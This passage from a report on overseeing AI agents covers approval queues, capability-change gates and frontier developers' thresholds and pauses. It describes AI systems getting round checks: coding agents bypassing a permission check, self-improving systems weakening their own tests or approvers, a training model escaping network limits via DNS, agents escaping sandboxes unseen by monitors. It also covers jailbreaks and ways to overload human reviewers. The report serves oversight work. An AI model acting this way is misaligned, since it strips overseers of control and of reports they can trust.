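which occupies four analysts completely. With only three, the utility can review 90 requests an hour, and the queue grows by 30. After one hour, a new request waits 20 minutes for an analyst. At the end of an eight-hour shift, 240 requests are waiting and a new one takes two hours and 40 minutes to reach the front.

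Even four analysts are not enough in practice, because requests arrive in bursts and people who are busy every minute never have time to catch up. If arrivals and review times are random, the average wait with five analysts settles at about a minute.

The three analysts can also keep up by spending 90 seconds on each request instead of two minutes. If the number of requests doubles during an attack, they have 45 seconds. A single analyst who had to approve every action of one agent working at 20 actions a minute would have three seconds for each. At some point she is only pressing a button, and the agent is in effect working unsupervised. The controller cannot distinguish a reflex approval from a careful one, because both satisfy the guard condition. An approval mode with too few staff therefore leads to either delays or reflex approvals, and reflex approvals are harder to notice because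 work continues.

An intruder can create the shortage deliberately. If four analysts are just keeping up, false alerts that cause 30 extra requests an hour have the same effect as sending one of them home. The request that matters can then end up at the back of a long queue, or reach an analyst who has approved the previous hundred.

### What could make supervision work

The most promising remedy is to ask people less often. If the utility let its agent take nine out of ten of these actions without asking, because staff can easily undo them, 12 requests an hour would remain, and a single analyst could spend up to five minutes on each. The gain depends on how many of the dangerous requests are among the 12. If a filter sent people 89 per cent of them, the same rate as the automatic check in Anthropic's test, the analysts would need to catch only about 15 per cent of those they saw to match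 the paid testers, who saw everything. Almost any improvement in attention would then be a net gain. However, attackers would target the filter, and Anthropic's own figures show that such checks can miss attacks designed to defeat them. In a test by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate was 12 per cent before improvements and 7 per cent afterwards.

At 30 requests an hour, an analyst reaches her fiftieth after an hour and 40 minutes. The utility could rotate staff before then, but this would have limited benefit because the testers caught only about 17 per cent of dangerous commands even when they were fresh.

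A mode display should state the current mode, what the agent may now do alone, who or what last changed the mode, and when the mode is due to end. Sarter and Woods suggest announcing changes by sound or touch, because supervisors are often looking at something else. They also recommend showing what the automation will do next. The simulator study also warns against signalling trouble by making something disappear, since people are slow to notice an absence. NASA training material states that transparency can reduce the problems that come with more automation. The evidence is not strong, though. Wickens and colleagues found no effect of display design in their 18 experiments, but they had too few suitable studies to rule one out.

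Sarter and Woods consider reducing the number of modes more important than any display. This conflicts with setting permissions separately for each action, which is otherwise the more precise design. Even the nine combinations of levels for isolating computers and revoking credentials are probably too many for staff to remember during an attack. The utility could let the controller enforce the detailed table but allow only the three or four combinations that staff have practised.

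It is harder to keep an analyst from simply adopting the agent's conclusion. She could see the logins first and record what she would do before the agent's proposal is revealed. People tend to remember and understand a choice better when they have made it themselves, and Wickens and colleagues use this to explain why people lose skill when automation selects actions. This method takes longer because the analyst has to do the whole job. If each request takes five minutes instead of two, 120 requests an hour would need ten analysts, but 12 would need only one. The method therefore works only after the utility has cut the number of approvals. It also would not have saved the Patriot's target if the crew had formed their own judgement from the same mistaken symbol, so the analyst needs evidence that has not passed through the agent, such as a phone call to the engineer.

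Drills can reveal whether analysts know the mode when it matters. Asking them to recite the table is a poor test, since the pilots who had not disconnected the automatic throttle could still explain how it worked. Sarter and Woods also criticise freezing a simulation to ask people what is happening, because the question itself directs their attention. They prefer to build in events that call for different behaviour if the person has understood the situation. The utility could silently demote the agent during an exercise, then simulate an infected control-room computer. An analyst who knows the mode will isolate the computer herself or approve the agent's request at once, while one who does not will wait for the agent to act.

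Such exercises should include failures of the agent. None of the 18 experiments gave participants practice with a failing system beforehand, so the meta-analysis cannot show how much of the loss such practice would prevent. Each drill also provides a measured override time for SecODD's intervention probability. The utility should also record whether the analyst made the right decision.

### When the agent has to act first

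None of these remedies helps if the harm is done before an analyst has started reading. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) gives the example of a power grid that may have to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. Rules that require a person to approve the action cannot work on that timescale. The paper argues that authority then moves to the people who design the system's limits in advance. It proposes bounded autonomy, thresholds for calling in a person, records that auditors can check, and coordination between countries whose grids affect each other.

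The argument is correct about human reaction times, but it is less clear how many defensive actions are that urgent. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe their grid scenario as stylised and acknowledge that most systems in use today are tightly constrained and under human oversight. They note that even in the scenario, current practice would usually limit the automation to network actions, such as blocking traffic or isolating a segment. A person would have to authorise it to operate physical switches or change the logic of the relays that protect power lines.

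The harm a delay causes depends on how fast the attack spreads. If malicious software reaches another computer every two minutes, the utility loses two or three more machines during a five-minute review. If it reaches one every second, the utility loses 300. In the first case, the utility has time to require approval for any action that could itself cause an outage, but in the second, waiting for approval amounts to deciding to do nothing.

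A fast response also doesn't always require discretion. Yazdinejad and colleagues distinguish an agent that selects among several responses from a system that carries out a fixed instruction, and both can act in milliseconds. If the utility knows in advance that a certain signal should always isolate a certain segment, it can use a simple rule that engineers have checked. The machine-speed argument supports letting an agent use its own judgement only where the response has to be fast and nobody could have specified it beforehand.

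In those cases, the utility can limit what the agent does before a person catches up. It might let the agent revoke engineers' credentials on its own for up to 15 accounts, the number staff could restore in time, and then require it to wait. An analyst would learn of each action immediately and could stop the next one.

Reviewing actions afterwards removes the delay, but checking 120 actions an hour at two minutes each still takes four analysts. Analysts can work through a backlog once the attack is over, or a single analyst can check one action in four. With one-in-four checks, though, a wrong isolation has only a 25% chance of being caught in the review, and it may already have done its damage by then.

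Some actions are too urgent to wait for approval and cause harm that can't be undone, such as cutting the supply to a hospital to protect the rest of the grid. A faster analyst or a better display would not make an agent's judgement safe to rely on for these actions. The utility should leave them to simple protective equipment with verified behaviour, even if a capable agent might sometimes find a better response.

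## When does a change to the system need new approval?

An agent's permissions are based on evidence about one version of it, and analysts learn when to trust that version. A change to the system can make the evidence and the analysts' experience out of date even if the table of modes stays the same. The utility faced this problem when its vendor offered a model that could write scripts. The utility's capability-change gate has to catch such changes without delaying the many harmless ones that a working system needs. Whether to grant more autonomy to an unchanged agent is a separate decision that depends on the agent's record.

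### Changes that raise capability or void evidence

| Change | What it can do | Example at the utility |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Alter behaviour on any task, including tasks nobody retests | The agent starts treating all night-time logins as hostile |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | Weaken safeguards that the examples never mention | Training on past intrusions makes the agent quicker to isolate computers |
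| New tool | Add actions that the controller does not check | A script cuts off a computer by changing a firewall rule |
| Memory | Carry a mistake or a planted sentence into later tasks | The agent remembers a one-off exemption as a standing permission |
| Data access | Expose secrets and give intruders new places to plant text | The agent begins reading engineers' emails |
| Credentials | Turn a proposal into something the agent can carry out | A test account also works in the control room |
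| Delegation | Pass work to helpers that have other limits | A helper agent may restart servers that the main agent may not |
| Silent update by a supplier | Any of these, without notice | The vendor replaces the model overnight |

Changes to memory are the easiest to overlook because nobody installs anything. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no trace. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for the task and applies the skill again later. Deleting the record of the original task would not remove the skill.

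An approval can also lapse when the agent has not changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, lists new users, new tasks, recalibrated sensors, incidents and newly discovered hazards among the events that can invalidate a safety claim. It recommends analysing the impact of each safety-relevant change. A minor change may need only targeted regression tests, which check that earlier behaviour still works, while a change to core behaviour or physical authority may need a new evaluation of the whole system. By this standard, the utility could add a new model of office computer after a few targeted tests, but those would not be enough for adding the scripts.

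An approval gate that applies only when somebody submits a change will not catch silent updates. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that traditional safety certification assumes an organisation can freeze what it has certified, whereas many AI applications use models that another company may change without notice. The utility can require a fixed version in its contract and have the controller demote the agent to advisory mode if the version number changes. It could also send the model the same 150 randomly chosen test questions every morning. If an update changes 2 per cent of all answers, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one of the 150 will change. Because a language model's answers vary somewhat even without an update, the utility would first have to measure the normal variation.

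### An upgrade pipeline for robots

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, designed a complete gate for robots whose skills come as separate modules, such as one for grasping objects. The robot's planner stays fixed and only the modules change. A new version of a module starts as a candidate while the old version keeps working, and it faces four checks:

- *Interface*: can the existing planner still call the module? The check compares inputs, outputs, preconditions and the other software it needs.
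- *Policy*: do the existing rules cover everything the new version can do, including any new permissions it requests?
- *Behaviour*: how does the new version differ in its success rate, speed, retries, rule violations, anomalies and need for recovery?
- *Recovery*: if the new version fails, can the system still notice, stop safely and return to the old one?

As with Zabolotnii's gates, a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad result on another. An interface failure leads to rejection, and a policy failure leads to rejection or human review. A version that behaves badly may continue only in tests, and one with weak recovery may run only under monitoring tied to a rollback.

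Qin and colleagues give the example of a new version of a grasping module that succeeds more often because it grips 40 per cent harder and skips an alignment check. Each grasp is within the force limit and the alignment check was optional, so the new version breaks none of the rules that govern individual actions. Only a comparison with the old version shows that anomalies have risen from 5 to 18 per cent and that the rollback procedure relied on the alignment check.

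The candidate passes through seven stages:

1. *Registration.* The system records the candidate's origin, declared changes and permissions. The candidate cannot run yet.
2. *Compatibility checks.* The system applies the four checks, though the behavioural one needs recordings from the next two stages.
3. *Sandbox.* The candidate performs standard tasks in isolation, with added noise, delays and missing tools.
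4. *Shadow operation.* The candidate runs in shadow beside the active version, on the same inputs.
5. *Gated activation.* The candidate takes over, under conditions that depend on the setting. The same version may run freely in simulation, conditionally on a real robot, and not at all near people.
6. *Monitoring.* The system watches for worse performance, anomalies and rule violations, and can restrict the new version.
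7. *Rollback and audit.* If the new version drifts too far, the system restores the old one and records what happened.

The utility's gate already included several of these steps but had no recovery check. Before admitting the new model, the utility should also have confirmed that staff could still undo the model's actions.

### What the experiment found

Qin and colleagues tested the pipeline on a simulated robot arm that grasped, aligned and placed objects. For each of the three skills they made six sound upgrades and eight deliberately faulty ones, 42 in all. The compatibility checks stopped 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the sound ones. The six faulty upgrades that passed were borderline cases, which the later stages were meant to catch.

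They then compared three approaches over six rounds of upgrades, repeating the whole sequence 15 times. These are the averages for the last round:

| Approach | Tasks completed | Activated upgrades that led to unsafe behaviour | Episodes that broke or nearly broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% | 10.2% |
| Install every upgrade at once | 72.9% | 60.0% | 28.2% |
| Use the pipeline | 67.4% | 0% | 9.4% |

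The safety difference between the pipeline and unrestricted upgrading is large and unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.003). But zero unsafe activations in 15 repetitions is still compatible with a true rate of up to 18 per cent of repetitions, by the arithmetic for clean records.

The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that the pipeline keeps most of the benefit of upgrading. Compared with making no upgrades, unrestricted upgrading raised the task completion rate by 7.4 percentage points and the pipeline raised it by 1.9. Results varied so much between repetitions that the gap between the two might be due to chance (*p* = 0.094), but the averages suggest that the pipeline lost about three-quarters of the gain.

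A further test, run entirely in the simulator, applied the pipeline under three sets of rules, for simulation, for a real robot and for work near people. The pipeline intercepted every faulty upgrade under all three. The paper also reports "false accept" rates of 54, 59 and 64 per cent, which cannot be correct as labelled if every faulty upgrade was intercepted. The paper's discussion treats these figures as the share of candidates rejected, some of them sound. If they do measure the rejection of sound upgrades, the pipeline refused more than half of them, which would regularly hold up an organisation's work.

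Shadow operation accounted for 40 per cent of the problems found before activation. It caught modules that retried too often under realistic timing, a problem the sandbox missed. Using recordings of the full pipeline, the researchers estimated that 6.2 per cent of activated upgrades would have led to unsafe behaviour without shadow operation, 12.5 per cent without the sandbox, and 16.7 per cent with only the interface and policy checks. When they reran two of the variants, the results differed by less than two percentage points.

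Rollback worked in only 79.6 per cent of attempts, so having it available is a poor reason to relax the earlier checks. The success rate may be lower on real robots, because a simulator can restore an earlier state instantly, whereas a real arm might be holding something.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that they built the faults to violate the same four properties that the checks measure. The experiment therefore shows that the pipeline can find the kinds of fault its designers anticipated. No human attacker took part in the tests. A new model for the utility's agent could also fail in a way that the checks do not measure.

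### How many test runs a new version needs

Behavioural tests are expensive when failures are rare. Suppose the utility's current agent makes a wrong isolation in 0.5 per cent of cases and wants to know whether a new version has doubled that to 1 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80 per cent chance, called the *power* of the test, of detecting a real one. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, the number of runs for each version is about

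*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With failure rates of 1 and 0.5 per cent, *n* is about 4,700 trials of each version. The utility would expect 47 failures from the worse version and 23 or 24 from the better one. With only 300 trials of each, it would expect three failures from the worse version and one or two from the better one, and the worse version would fail no more often than the better one about a third of the time.

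If each run replays three minutes of network activity, 4,700 runs take almost ten days on one copy of the network. With weekly updates, the next version would arrive before the utility had finished testing the previous one. More copies would solve that, but the utility would still be short of people to review the results. An analyst who needed two minutes to judge each result would spend about four working weeks on one version.

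Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number needed, because the utility then has to consider only the cases where one version fails and the other does not. The number is lowest, about 1,600, when the new version makes every mistake the old one made and adds some of its own. It rises if the two versions fail on different cases or if an agent's answers vary from run to run.

An organisation that updates every week therefore needs to automate most of its testing to rule out a doubling of a small failure rate with each update. Otherwise, it can update less often and test several changes together, although a failed test then won't show which change was responsible. It can also concentrate its tests on the actions a change is likely to affect, or admit the new version in advisory mode, as the utility did, and collect the missing evidence while a person still carries out every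 action.

### Three legal designs

Regulators of AI systems, medical devices and nuclear plants have each had to decide which changes an organisation may make without approval.

Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of a high-risk AI system must carry out a conformity assessment before selling it and again after any *substantial modification*. The assessment checks the system against the Act's requirements. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

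Providers assess most high-risk systems in critical infrastructure themselves, so a new assessment can mean that the same company checks its own work again. The utility's agent might not come under these rules, because according to the Act's introductory recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity do not count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a medical device. Under guidance finalised in December 2024 for devices with AI, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and install them, and assesses their benefits and risks. It may then make those changes without a new application if it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. The manufacturer may not install an update under the plan if the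 update fails the plan's tests.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.59 covers changes that nobody planned. Under the version adopted in 1999, a plant may make a change without prior approval only if the change does not alter the technical specifications and meets none of eight criteria. Otherwise, the plant needs a licence amendment. Six of the criteria cover changes that would cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of accidents or equipment malfunctions, or that could cause a new type of accident or a malfunction with a new result. The other two cover the limits that protect the barriers around radioactive material, and departures from the approved methods of safety analysis. The plant must keep a written justification for each change it makes without approval and send the regulator a summary at least every two years.

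| | EU AI Act | FDA plan | 10 CFR 50.59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the organisation settles in advance | The changes it foresees | The changes, the tests and the pass marks | The criteria for judging any change |
| Who judges a later change | The provider | The manufacturer, following the plan | The plant, with a written justification |
| What needs new approval or assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | A significant change outside the plan | A change to the technical specifications, or one that meets any of the eight criteria |

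The designs suit different kinds of change. If the utility retrains its agent every month on new login records, a plan like the FDA's works well, because staff can agree on the test cases and pass mark once. The plan could allow each retrained version as long as its permissions stay the same and it makes no more wrong isolations than the last fully approved version. The scripting model would fall outside the plan. It would also need approval under criteria like the nuclear ones, because a script could cause a new type of accident.

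The nuclear criteria depend on a detailed safety report that lists the accidents engineers have already analysed. AI systems rarely have anything comparable. Lee and colleagues observe that people discover what a large model can do after training it, instead of specifying it beforehand. A utility that applied the criteria strictly would have to send almost every new general-purpose model for full approval, since nobody could rule out a malfunction with a result that had not been analysed. That may be the right outcome for a new model, but the criteria are more useful for changes to tools, data and credentials, whose effects staff can trace.

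A change that needs no approval can still mislead the people who use the system. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) examine what happens when users cannot tell why the same input now produces a different output. They argue that the EU Act's test is too coarse because a permitted update can still alter how much users should rely on the system. They propose disclosing a change only when it is relevant enough to the person concerned, since announcing every update would overload users. The utility could notify its analysts whenever a new version would have handled more than 2 per cent of last month's alerts differently, and show them a few of those alerts.

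### Less autonomy for a system that learns

A robot that learns on the job can change without a new release that an approval gate could check. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the robotics company Wybe Labs, addresses this by limiting a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. Its scale runs from A0, where a person operates the robot remotely, to A5, full autonomy, which Eide and Holt think present evidence does not support. These levels do not match those in other schemes that use the same letters.

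| How the robot learns | Highest level allowed |
|---|---|
| Its software is frozen | A4, limited high autonomy |
| It changes only through tested, numbered releases | A4 |
| It learns on site | A3, conditional autonomy |
| It learns from a whole fleet of robots | A2, supervised autonomy, unless each site has its own gate |

A less adaptable robot may hold more autonomy than one that keeps improving, because evidence about a robot goes out of date faster when it learns. In an example for a care home, a robot that delivers meals needs at least 400 supervised hours, or 50 eight-hour days, before it can move from A2 to A3. If it learned on site during that time, the robot that staff promoted on day 50 would differ from the one they had observed in the first week.

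The 400 hours are also weaker evidence than they seem. The robot is allowed at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in the whole period, but a robot that needed only one could still have a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as proposals, and nobody has yet tested whether the caps prevent accidents.

The caps don't depend on what a robot learns. A robot that learns where a new cupboard is has the same limit as one that learns when it may disregard a warning, though the second has changed more. Freezing the software also doesn't keep the evidence about it valid if the building or the residents change. But the caps are easy to apply, and they give designers a reason to put learning through a gate. If the utility's agent wrote its own memories during work, the utility could keep it out of high-impact mode until staff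 had tested each batch of memories. The agent would then resemble a robot with numbered releases.

### What a gate costs

While a security patch waits for approval, attackers can exploit the weakness it repairs. If they have a 1 per cent chance of doing so each day, the chance of an attack during a two-week review is 13 per cent. The utility can instead install the patch the same day, put the agent in advisory mode and restore its permissions once the tests are complete. This doesn't work for a patch to the controller, because the controller enforces advisory mode. In that case, the identity system should withdraw the agent's credentials for making changes until staff have checked the new controller.

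Any limit also encourages people to split a change into pieces that stay below it. If an agent's failure rate starts at 0.5 per cent and rises by a tenth with each of eight updates, it ends at about 1.07 per cent, more than double. Detecting the first step, from 0.5 to 0.55 per cent, would take about 328,000 runs per version, so comparing each version with the one before would almost certainly miss the trend. Small increases can add up in this way even when nobody intends to evade the gate. The utility should therefore compare every candidate with the last version that had a full review, and require another full review after a set number of small changes.

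Small changes, like operating modes, can be dangerous in combination. Gong and colleagues list as an open problem whether updates that are safe individually remain safe together, especially when memories, tools and permissions all change. If the utility approved a messaging tool in March and access to staff records in April, the agent could then send those records to an outsider. Reviewers need to see all the system's permissions as well as the latest addition.

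Reviewing changes can become as routine as approving an agent's requests. If one person with 1,600 working hours a year reviews 400 changes, each gets four hours. If the reviewer instead screens each change for half an hour and selects 40 for full review, the screening takes 200 hours and leaves 35 hours for each of the 40. But a dangerous change that the screening misclassifies gets only half an hour. Changes that add a tool, a credential or a route to another agent should therefore go to full review automatically, however small they look.

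### Systems that change themselves

An AI system may write new skills for itself, retrain itself or alter the program that produces its updates. If it can also alter the tests for those updates, it can get an update through by making the tests easier. Gong and colleagues therefore argue that the power to approve a lasting change should be separate from the power to propose it. When an update affects the evaluator or the update process, approval must come from an authority that the update cannot modify or replace.

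Suppose a system proposes 20 harmful updates, and its approver misses 5 per cent of such updates. If the system cannot alter or disable the approver, one harmful update gets through on average. If each harmful update disables the approver once installed, the first miss lets in every later update, and the average rises to about eight, even though the approver was just as accurate at the start.

For the utility, the protected part must include the test cases, the program that scores them, the gate's code, the keys that authorise an installation, the list of approvers, and the earlier version used for comparison. The agent may suggest a better test, but a person should install it from an account that the agent cannot use. Similarly, under the nuclear rule, a plant that departs from its approved method of safety analysis generally needs a licence amendment even if it changes no equipment.

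A separate approver can still be wrong. Gong and colleagues warn that a second evaluator may share the blind spots of the first. They also show how an intact evaluator can make a system worse. In their example, one proposed update leads to harmful actions in 10 per cent of cases and another in 30 per cent. If the evaluator scores updates only on task completion and always prefers the second, the system's rate of harm is ten percentage points higher than if the evaluator had chosen at random. Auditors can detect such a preference only if the utility keeps the rejected updates and tests them too.

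Rollback is also harder once a system builds on its own changes, because removing a bad skill leaves behind any later skills, workflows or models that drew on it. Gong and colleagues recommend recording where each update came from and what now depends on it, so that staff can quarantine and retest those dependents. The agent must not be able to edit that record either, or an update could erase the evidence of its own origins.

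## How do AI developers decide whether a more capable model may proceed?

Before the utility tests its vendor's new model, another company has already decided to train and sell it. Large AI developers use their own capability-change gate to make that decision. They define a capability threshold in advance and test each new model against it. The result determines which safeguards the model needs, and the company then decides whether to continue training it, let employees use it, release it or hold it back. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers' policies also tend to include conditions for halting development and an intention to run tests that do not underestimate the model's capabilities.

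### What a threshold triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability and sets two thresholds for each:

| Capability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without people |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-protected targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
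| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher of 2024 a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Automates AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

A model that reaches High capability needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would meet a Critical standard, the framework requires it to "halt further development". The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

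OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is meant for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, calls the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high, and says it is unclear how much assurance the safeguards against misuse must provide. The unclear standard for safeguards is the most serious problem, because a model that reaches a threshold needs safeguards, and whether it may proceed depends on how good they have to be.

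The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, uses *critical capability levels*, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. The company also runs early-warning tests so that it can prepare before a model reaches one of these levels. For example, if models gain five points a month on a test and safeguards take four months to build, the warning must come at least 20 points below the critical level. But a single new model that gains 30 points could pass both the warning point and the critical level at once.

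Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a different structure. Its main parts are recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of Anthropic's own safety goals, and reports on the risks of its models.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical threshold

GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity; it had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Astra went through the gate in less than a month. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments.

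OpenAI acted on the uncertain result by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, and better protection for the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that were new to V8's maintainers. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying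 computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. It planned to offer them next through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive security work.

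### What the gate changed

The possible Critical rating made Astra slower and more expensive to develop. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) that a significant number of Astra tasks were still paused until it could move them to more secure environments. It had also expanded its monitoring from some to all uses of Astra with tools. It estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

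OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried five jailbreaks would get past Astra's refusals at least once 36 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for Sol. Refusals alone would not stop a patient attacker, and OpenAI adds separate programs that look for misuse.

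Another monitor checks the released model for unauthorised actions. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it may prompt the user to review the action. If a customer's own software is running the model, the task stops. Stopping the task is safer than asking the user, because the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment rarely blocked a dangerous command. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defenders' work.

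The framework called for a complete halt to Astra's development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, but some training and testing continued throughout August under the new controls. OpenAI's posts describe these controls without giving a pass mark that an outsider could have checked, although OpenAI could argue that the controls were the standard and that it paused whatever fell short of them. By the time the company formally rated Astra Critical, it had also concluded that the safeguards were good enough for release.

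The rating also did not keep such capabilities off the market. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November OpenAI gave a few approved customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model designed to find software weaknesses and turn them into attacks. OpenAI says the model had helped develop working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown. In both cases, the gate determined who could use the capability and under what supervision.

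### The stops of 2026

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. Much of that work was *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts.

| What stopped | Trigger | Length | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of advanced models in research systems where they could run code or use internet tools | The attack on Hugging Face in July | Varied from task to task | A more limited and secure way of running code |
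| RL training of the latest models meant for release | The attack, and early signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| The largest planned RL run | The same | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Astra work that fell short of the new security standard | The finding of 7 August | Varied; much of it still paused on 18 August | A move to an environment that met the standard |
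| Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | A model in training reached the internet on 20 September | 11 days | Attack tests, repairs, and training without internet access |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI needed more time to meet its safety standards | No release date announced by 18 November | Meeting those standards |

Anthropic also halted some evaluations and training environments in August.

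OpenAI's pause in August covered only part of the company's work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued. Of the stops in the table, only the pause in Astra work resulted from a capability threshold alone. Most of the others came after a model had escaped its restrictions.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, restarting training and internal use. It had paused after a model used a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to get around the network's restrictions. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI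 strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That response was much faster than in July, but the breach happened only 23 days after OpenAI had judged its environments secure enough to restart the largest run.

Before the October restart, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and errors in the systems' settings, and used them to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI made repairs and concluded that the agents had found no route they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Such attacks are a better restart test than a list of completed repairs because they can reveal weaknesses that nobody has reported. However, OpenAI's conclusion does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, and later models will probably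 be better at finding them.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes the new offline environments, appeared on 23 October, three weeks after the restart. OpenAI has also built a central control that can stop a research task's model from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the computers that run the model, so research teams do not each have to build their own stop. At the speed of the utility's agent, a model would take about 12 more actions in 35 seconds, compared with 360 in the 18 minutes before anyone began to review September's alert. Most of the remaining delay is therefore the time taken to notice a problem and decide what to do.

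### Should developers commit to pausing in advance?

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky argued that developers should commit to fixed conditions. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer must delay it until specified safeguards are in place. People who disagree about whether the capability will ever appear can still agree on what to do if it does. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* similarly recommends that developers set thresholds and safeguards beforehand and be prepared to pause if the safeguards are missing. Setting the conditions early means that a company doesn't have to choose them once a model is ready, when it has the most money at stake.

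Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises Anthropic's reasons. Governments had acted slowly on AI safety and were putting competitiveness first. Anthropic also thought it might be unable to meet the higher safety levels alone, and cited a RAND report's conclusion that robustly protecting model weights against state attackers was "currently not possible". A company that commits to meeting such levels before proceeding, but cannot meet them, has to stop indefinitely while its rivals carry on.

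Whether a pause by one company reduces the danger depends on what its rivals do. Let *a* be the risk of a catastrophe if the company goes ahead without the safeguards, *c* the risk if it pauses and then continues with them, and *b* the risk if a less careful rival takes the lead. If *q* is the probability that the pause gives the rival the lead, pausing is safer when

*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *c* < *a*

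Suppose *a* is 4 per cent, *c* is 1 per cent and *b* is 6 per cent. Pausing is then safer as long as *q* is below 60 per cent. If the company thinks its rival is more reckless and puts *b* at 10 per cent, the limit falls to 33 per cent. Nobody can measure these numbers well, and a company that wants to continue has a motive to judge its rival reckless. Two rivals may both reason this way and go ahead, at a risk of 4 per cent or more, when a joint pause would reduce it to 1 per cent. Anthropic's new policy partly reflects this, because it separates what the company will do alone from the safeguards it recommends for everyone.

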